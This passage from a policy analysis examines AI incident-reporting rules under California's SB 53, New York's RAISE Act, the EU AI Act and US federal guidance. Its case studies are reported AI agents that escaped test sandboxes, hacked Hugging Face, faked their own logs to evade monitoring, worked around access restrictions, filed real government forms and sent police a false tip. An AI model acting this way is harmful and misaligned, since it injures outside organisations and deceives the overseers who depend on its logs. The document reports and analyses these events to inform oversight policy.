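| Receiving body | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Public records requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |
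| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California and New York can each let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own. California's office may designate a federal standard only if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks California law. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar power for the New York office.

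### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

Snow told the August hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, but he did not say which part of the definition he meant. Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds for computing power, company size, deaths and property damage, and Snow replied that his office was still evaluating them.

The breach fairly clearly falls outside three of the four categories. There is no sign that the agents took a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt. Control of the agents was plainly lost, but that category covers only a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury".

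The agents' conduct also fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. But the definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the breach caused far less harm than that.

The deception category is harder to rule out because it requires no injury or damage. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cited METR's review in reporting that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring.

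The exclusion in California's law covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, so the exclusion probably does not apply, although KQED reported in July, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could counter that a hacking test without the usual safeguards encourages agents to attack whatever restrains them.

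The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition doesn't specify how large an increase is material. Someone could argue that the incident qualifies because hundreds of agents breaking into a company together make a billion-dollar attack much easier to imagine, or that it doesn't because the damage was limited and OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test. The developer makes the first judgement, since it decides whether to file.

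The officials' conclusion is therefore sound for three categories and debatable for the fourth. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its review. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This reasonably describes the law's purpose, but it does not explain why the faked logs did not qualify as reportable.

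The category affects when a report would have been due. If the agents' use of the message board in late May had counted as a critical safety incident, and OpenAI had recognised it as one, a report would have been due in mid-June, almost a month before the breach. A report on the breach itself would have been less useful. If the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

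### Reactions and proposed changes

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended it in July. He told KQED that he had worked hard with Governor Gavin Newsom to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, and that the work was not finished. By September he was comparing it unfavourably with his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

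Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, also thinks SB 1047 would have helped, by starting work on mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent such losses of control. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret their opposition. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

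Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that SB 53 left "gaping holes", because a cyberattack could be very serious without doing a billion dollars of damage. She expected the companies' voluntary disclosures to be more helpful than reports under the law. That may be true of the Hugging Face breach, but the companies chose what to disclose and when. Mission Local noted that reporters, rather than OpenAI, revealed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May.

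SB 53's computing threshold also leaves some incidents outside mandatory reporting. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages reports about such models but does not require them. Guru suggested reconsidering the threshold.

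Matias and Zhang make a similar criticism of the RAISE Act. They would base the rules on how autonomously a system acts, where companies deploy it and what tools it can use. They cite University of Toronto research in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. They warn that the Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file.

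OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November his office announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that he now plans an executive order to let agencies put new AI rules into effect faster.

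In New York, Governor Hochul is also considering kill switches. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit the computing power companies use, StateScoop reported in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

Whether a breach like Hugging Face's must be reported depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. Audits and kill switches would not by themselves make such a breach reportable, and SB 53's process for updates does not cover that definition. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to report but not which events they report.

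The Legislature could delete the five words about death and injury from the loss-of-control category. The July breach would then qualify, but so might a case in which an agent ignores an instruction and deletes a test file. A narrower amendment could cover any loss of control in which a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. It would have covered the July breach and Anthropic's three cases, if the models were above the computing threshold, but not the escape that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

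## Serious incident reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, to report to a national regulator. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. Only the Article 55 duty applies today, because legislators have delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

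### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
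- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is wider than California's in some respects. A single serious injury is enough, regardless of how much computing power went into the system, and a violation of rights counts even if nobody is injured. The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person acts on a bad output, such as a doctor who gives the wrong treatment because a program misread a scan. The definition excludes near misses.

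The definition does not say how bad harm must be to count as serious, and DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that its terms are vague. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 helps a little. According to the law firm Hunton, its examples of malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. The law firm Freshfields reports that companies assessing environmental damage should consider the earlier state of the environment, how long the damage lasts, how far it spreads and how reversible it is. An agent that leaves its sandbox is plainly behaving unexpectedly, so the dispute will be about whether it did enough harm to count as serious.

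### Reports about high-risk systems

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. If a German company sells a hiring program and a fault makes it illegally reject disabled applicants in Ireland, the company must report to the Irish market surveillance authority, because the incident occurred there.

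The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the rules as amended in July 2026. The company must report the incident as soon as it has established that its program caused it, or probably did, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. If the program has done the same to applicants in France and Spain, this may be a "widespread infringement", which shortens the deadline to two days. The company may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

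After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The regulator has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which under EU product law can include ordering a recall.

An employer that uses the program and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator. If it cannot reach the provider, it must follow Article 73 itself. Hennis (2026) explains in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the provider comes first because it is the one that can investigate the system.

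The AI Act requires less reporting from industries that already have their own reporting rules. Under Article 73, makers of medical devices need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. If the software in an infusion pump poisons a patient, the manufacturer reports it under the medical device rules instead. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the same limit for finance. These limits spare companies from reporting the same event twice, but some of the gravest AI incidents may never enter the records kept under the AI Act.

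Hennis concludes that the reporting rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which legislators passed this year, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Before the delay, the European Commission expected reporting to begin in August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft and reporting template for comment until 26 September 2025. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists among its aims an early warning system that lets regulators spot harmful patterns, and clear accountability for providers.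 Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems achieve both aims. The draft does not cover reports under Article 55.

### Reports about the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

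The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the deadlines in days. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI signed it in 2025. A developer that has not signed must still report, but has to show in some other way that it complies.

| Outcome | Deadline under Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Deadline under the Code (models with systemic risk) |
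|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | None of its own |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | None of its own | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting period under Article 73 starts when the provider (or sometimes the business using the system) becomes aware of the incident, but under the Code it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which could be much later. For example, OpenAI connected the Hugging Face breach with its own agents three or four days after the breach became public.

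A first report under the Code must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the available material on the model's part in the incident. It must also state what the developer has done or will do, and anything it recommends the authorities do. This is considerably more than the four items California requires. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving it, the developer must send a final report that adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. If the developer lacks some of the information at any stage, it must say so in the report.

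Developers who sign also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. They keep the relevant records for at least five years.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that, under the Code, near misses count when a developer reassesses the risks of its models. But a near miss alone does not require a report to the AI Office. OpenAI would not have had to report the escape that its staff saw in May, but after the July breach, a full account of the chain of events should have included it.

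According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission published a separate template for these reports on 4 November 2025, and the template follows the Code's list. The Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker than a safe harbor, because the Commission does not promise to keep a report's contents out of a case against the company that sent it.

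The duty to report has applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI discovered its part in the breach.

### One repository or many

Each EU member state designates its own bodies to receive reports, and some designate several. Ireland has named 13 competent authorities and nine fundamental rights bodies, according to an official speaking at a conference covered in the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*. The quality of the information these bodies collect will vary with their staffing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* warns that enforcement depends on member states properly designating these authorities and giving them adequate resources.

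The national regulator must immediately notify the European Commission of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted on it. Under Article 73, these notices go through the channel that EU countries already use to alert one another to dangerous products. If an incident infringes fundamental rights, the regulator must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission.

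The AI Office receives reports about general-purpose models directly. It also receives Article 73 reports about the high-risk systems it supervises, mainly those made by the same company as the model inside them. The Commission should therefore receive at least a notice of every serious incident reported under the Act, which is the closest the EU comes to a central record.

The faulty hiring program could produce notices from Ireland, France and Spain, plus a fourth report, on a different template, from the developer of the underlying model. The Act does not require anyone to merge the four into one case. The EU database it creates lists high-risk systems, not incidents. Article 73 also does not require the Commission to send lessons back to the companies that could use them. Commission staff could do all of this voluntarily, and it would be easier if every report carried a common case number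 and the name of the underlying model.

Article 78, on confidentiality, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. The same protection covers whatever a developer submits under Article 55. Authorities may still exchange information with one another, issue warnings, and share confidential material with regulators outside the EU who have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The AI Office could probably have warned other developers in July about how agents were escaping from sandboxes, as long as it left out OpenAI's secrets.

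Article 78 could make it hard for a clearinghouse to keep old reports. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Analysts need old reports to find patterns, including reports on cases that closed years ago. An authority would have to treat finding patterns as one of its purposes from the start, or keep only de-identified summaries.

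### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI notified the AI Office. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before the incidents became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, that means by 21 July. If the company became aware of its models' role on 20 July, the Code gave it until 25 July to report, so this notice was in time. However, the officials described a briefing, and the date of the formal report is not public.

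It is harder to say which part of the definition the breach met. Nobody died, and there is no sign of lasting disruption to critical infrastructure. The theft of data and code may or may not count as serious harm to property. If the data included personal information, the breach might also have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

The Code most clearly supports a duty to report, since it lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches with a five-day deadline. But its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so OpenAI could have argued that the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four outcomes in Article 3(49).

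*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market, so whether OpenAI must report the breach could depend on which models happened to take part. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the unreleased research model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, its involvement gives the AI Office a firm basis for demanding a report. The disabled safeguards should not change this, because the Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as the same model. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the whole event was testing of an unreleased model.

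*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers read the exemption more broadly and think it puts testing entirely outside the Act. An earlier article, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), suggested that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

There are arguments on the other side. The Code commits developers to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) refers to incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. The European Commission also says the rules for these models address AI that acts outside human control. The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the agents' escape into the real world fits it poorly,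 because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

The narrower view, that GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement made the breach reportable, seems the most defensible if the model was on the market and the harm was serious enough. Oddly, under this view the duty to report could be weakest for the models most able to break out, because a company's most capable models are often ones it has not yet released.

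OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it reads the duty narrowly. Its agents also turned a dormant German-language wiki into a message board, and in May they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems episode and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempt. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal report on the episode, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, though its headline presents the lack of a report as a failure to follow EU rules.

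The case for reporting the wiki incident is weaker. Of the four outcomes, Hennis finds only property damage even arguable, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event. Hennis wrote on 8 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Euractiv's account is more likely because it had spoken to the Commission.

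### What the Commission did next

At first the Commission only talked to the two companies. Its officials said in July that they expected more information and would see whether they needed to follow up formally. Fortune (2026) reported that when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, it was adding 38 people to the AI Office and had launched a tool for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers can use the tool to tell the AI Office about incidents that a developer has decided not to report.

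By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). In early September, spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that providers had to be precise about the measures they planned.

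Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has not named the companies, but she has said that the requests to leading developers cover external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

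A formal request has more force than an invitation to talk. A company can be fined just for refusing a request or giving misleading answers, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and can interview its staff. EU rules do not require the Commission to commission an outside investigation, however, which GovAI considers a weakness. Unless the AI Office uses its own powers to examine the models and the test environment, it will have to judge OpenAI's account largely from what OpenAI gives it.

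The research exemption could also limit this inquiry. If the Act does not cover testing an unreleased model, OpenAI could refuse to answer questions about the research model for the same reason it could have withheld a report.

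## Reporting to the United States federal government

No federal law specifically requires AI developers to report AI incidents. Since October 2026 the White House has told them to report incidents anyway, and three federal agencies have published voluntary guidance on handling them. Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, but Congress has passed none. A developer that did not report an agent's escape would therefore be more likely to anger the administration than to be fined, unless another law applied.

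### Anthropic's October disclosures

The White House acted after Anthropic described unintended actions its Claude models had taken in tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, groups the cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

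Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that soon named two of them: the State Department, which received visa applications from the agents through its website, and the Philadelphia police, who got a false tip about a homicide.

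Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the agents filed the forms after practice environments failed to load. An agent told to complete a form on an imitation website might well look for the real site when the imitation doesn't load. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agents submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and that the State Department had not processed any of them when the problem came to light.

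The public therefore learned of the first form about five months after the agent filed it. By then Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. The dates when it found the forms and told the State Department do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was slow. Its monitoring failed if it found the May form only in September, but if it found the form in May, it waited too long to report it.

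Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September. California would probably not have required Anthropic to report the cases, since nobody was hurt and the models do not seem to have deceived Anthropic to get around its controls. They still drew a stronger federal response than the Hugging Face breach, perhaps because the agents had turned up on government websites.

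### The White House's demand

President Trump had just created a task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force after the administration's preferred term for the technology. According to Cross, its leaders told AI companies to immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents and to cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional". In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. Two weeks earlier, the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

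*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires disclosure. That is too strong if it means a legal duty, because a task force cannot create one by issuing a statement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. The September accord between the White House and six AI companies also creates no legal duty, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

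The administration can still pressure companies through existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI under its consumer protection powers. In November the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the government planned to publish an overview of the laws that apply to US AI developers by the end of the month, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). Such an overview would help companies' lawyers, who currently have to work out for themselves whether an agent's misbehaviour triggers an older duty to report.

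A demand for immediate disclosure must also specify where to send reports and what to report. The Trump AI task force assigned Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, to build a reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from its first meeting, to settle how the government should handle AI. On 12 November, Michael told members about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

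### What the federal guidance counts as an incident

In mid-October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains the most precise federal definitions. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The NSA gathers intelligence and protects government systems, and CISA is the main civilian agency for cyber defence.

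Federal work on the subject began before the summer's breaches. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident response plans, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) reminded a NIST workshop in May in *AI Incident Management*. The breaches made the task more urgent and shifted attention to developers' own test environments. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the guidance focuses especially on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach was unreleased and had reduced safeguards.

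The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards must set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight, and they can be implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

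The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Most definitions of an AI incident separate near misses from incidents by whether anyone suffered harm, while the federal definition separates them by whether the operator's controls held. An escape that harms nobody is therefore a control incident under the federal definition, though most others would class it as a near miss.

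The table applies the federal definitions to some real and invented events.

| Event | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents get onto the internet in May | Control incident | They broke out of the limits OpenAI had set |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July | Control incident at OpenAI, cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face | The agents were the source and the servers were the target |
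| Claude sends a false tip to the police | Control incident, if significant | The agencies give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example |
| An agent finds a gap in its sandbox, and a monitor stops it before it can get out | Near miss | The controls held, but an escape was foreseeable |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out passwords | Neither | An attacker instructed the agent |
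| A criminal has a chatbot write software to rob a bank | Neither | A person instructed the model |

The definition therefore covers the escape in May, which neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report. It also covers the visa forms, even if the developer argues that it told the agent to submit a form and the agent did so. The agent went outside the intended scope of its task by using the real website, and the definition includes implicit limits as well as written ones.

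The word "significant" is more open to interpretation. The agencies recommend that each organisation set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and they list a scoring system among the areas for future work. Until they publish a common scale, one company could classify 20 false visa applications as a serious incident and another as a software bug.

The definition is also narrower than Michael's planned system in one respect. It excludes jailbreaks, because the user is instructing the model, and thefts of model weights, which may not involve an agent. Both are among the early warnings Michael wants, so his system will need categories beyond control incidents. It would also need a place for the cases in the last two rows of the table.

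### Whom companies should tell

Seven of the ten practices deal with preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding and recovering. The last three deal with reporting:

- practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties;
- practice 9 is to notify government;
- practice 10 is to share information publicly.

California's law requires only the second of these. A developer that follows all three would also warn the businesses its agents had attacked, so they can change their passwords, and would give other developers and the public enough information to look for similar problems. Practices 8 and 9 would both have applied when an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, because the affected party was a government.

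The guidance also recommends that companies set up channels for outsiders to report control incidents to them. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July only if it had known whose agents were in its servers. A central body could take the report without knowing whose agents were involved and ask every large developer to check its logs.

Developers are not legally required to follow the guidance, but a court deciding whether a developer was negligent might compare its conduct with the agencies' recommendations. The guidance could also become binding on some developers in California if the state accepted it as a substitute for its own reporting rules and those developers chose to follow it.

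Someone has to notice an incident before it can be reported under any of these rules. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, because there is too much data for people to review. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone and advises companies to work with independent outside auditors. The guidance also calls for senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. At OpenAI in June, on-call staff advised that a test run that had triggered an alert did not need to stop.

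The government may receive far more reports than the few cases in the news suggest. According to Johnson, many researchers at AI companies think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If companies reported 1,000 escapes a year and an analyst needed two days for each, the receiving body would need about nine analysts just to read and check them. That is affordable, but the body would have to hire people who can understand an agent's logs.

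It is also unsettled how the lessons would get back to developers. At NIST's workshop in May, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. A clearinghouse has to do both. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin on the workshop's report, still lists information sharing about incidents as an area for future work, along with evidence collection and a clearer division of responsibilities between the companies that develop, deploy and use a model.

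### Protection for companies that report

In mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to give companies "regulatory flexibility" for at least 12 months if they voluntarily disclose security flaws and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's summary of a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The task force also asked for clearer reporting requirements with less duplication.

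The evidence suggests that this relief is for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, though some accounts present it as relief for AI developers that disclose their models' misbehaviour. The newsletter describes the advice as limiting the attacked companies' liability because existing cybersecurity standards may be out of date now that attackers have better AI. It also mentions protecting operators of critical infrastructure from punitive action by regulators.

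Reports of the task force's meeting on 12 November make the same distinction. Constantin describes the standards for AI developers and the legal protection for infrastructure providers as separate ideas. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) lists operators in banking, energy and emergency services as the intended beneficiaries of the protection.

If an AI agent steals patient records from a hospital, the hospital may hesitate to tell the government because a regulator could punish it for weak security. The task force wants the regulator to hold back from punishing a hospital that reports, so that other hospitals hear about the attack sooner. This protection would not extend to the agent's developer unless the developer is itself the victim of an attack or an agency interprets "incidents" broadly.

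In the Hugging Face case, the advice would have protected the company that disclosed the incident first, but not OpenAI. This is the reverse of aviation's safe harbor, which protects the pilot who made the mistake. There are good reasons to treat victims more gently than the companies whose agents attacked them, but victims rarely know about near misses, and the advice gives developers, who do know about them, little new reason to report them.

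The advice is also weaker than a law, because agencies may decline to follow it and it does not stop customers or a state's attorney general from taking a company to court. Twelve months may be too short if a company discovers the full extent of a breach only after reporting the first signs.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies some legal protection. It lets them share information about threats with one another and with the government, and shields their defensive monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules. The Act expires in December 2026 unless Congress extends it. If it lapses, companies' lawyers may block exchanges that are now routine. Even if Congress renews it, the Act was written for cyber threats, so it would suit reports of a stolen password much better than reports of a false tip to the police.

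### The commitments of 3 December

On 3 December the White House published dated commitments by the six companies that had signed the September accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five.

| By the end of | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
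| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

None of the five pledges deals with incident reports. They are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor who reads test logs could find an escape that the company missed, and a board committee might ask why nobody had reported it. But a company could keep all five pledges without telling the government or the victim about an incident. Either Michael's reporting system or Congress would have to fill that gap.

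### Bills in Congress

Two bills from 2024, neither of which became law, would have added AI flaws to databases the government already runs. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have required NIST and CISA to include AI flaws in their systems for tracking software vulnerabilities. It would also have required them to set up a public database of AI safety and security incidents that companies could report to voluntarily. In the House, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have required NIST to add AI flaws to its National Vulnerability Database and work towards a voluntary system for tracking serious incidents.

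A vulnerability database is a poor substitute for an incident record because each entry describes a flaw in a particular product so that its users can fix it. The flaw that OpenAI's agents found in JFrog's software would fit that format easily, but it would be hard to enter the agents' message board, which arose from the behaviour of hundreds of agents in one company's test and which no software update would correct. This is presumably why both bills treated incidents separately.

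By December 2026 Congress had three larger proposals before it, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to report to California and New York. The proposals differ in how much the government would learn about incidents.

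| Proposal | Main difference | Bearing on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | A regulator would exist to receive information, but would have no federal standard to judge an escape against |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Approval would come too late for failures in earlier testing |
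| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could learn of an escape without waiting for a report |

Requiring approval before release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. Government evaluators inside OpenAI might have heard about the escape in May, but only if they had talked to the right team, because OpenAI's own leaders had not understood what that team had seen.

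The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would help victims such as Hugging Face recover their losses. It could also make developers more reluctant to report, because a victim might use a report to the regulator as evidence in a lawsuit. Legislators could reduce that risk by making reports mandatory and barring their use in court, while leaving victims free to obtain the underlying logs. They have some time to do this, since the draft has only one Republican backer and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

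## Proposals for the United Kingdom and Australia

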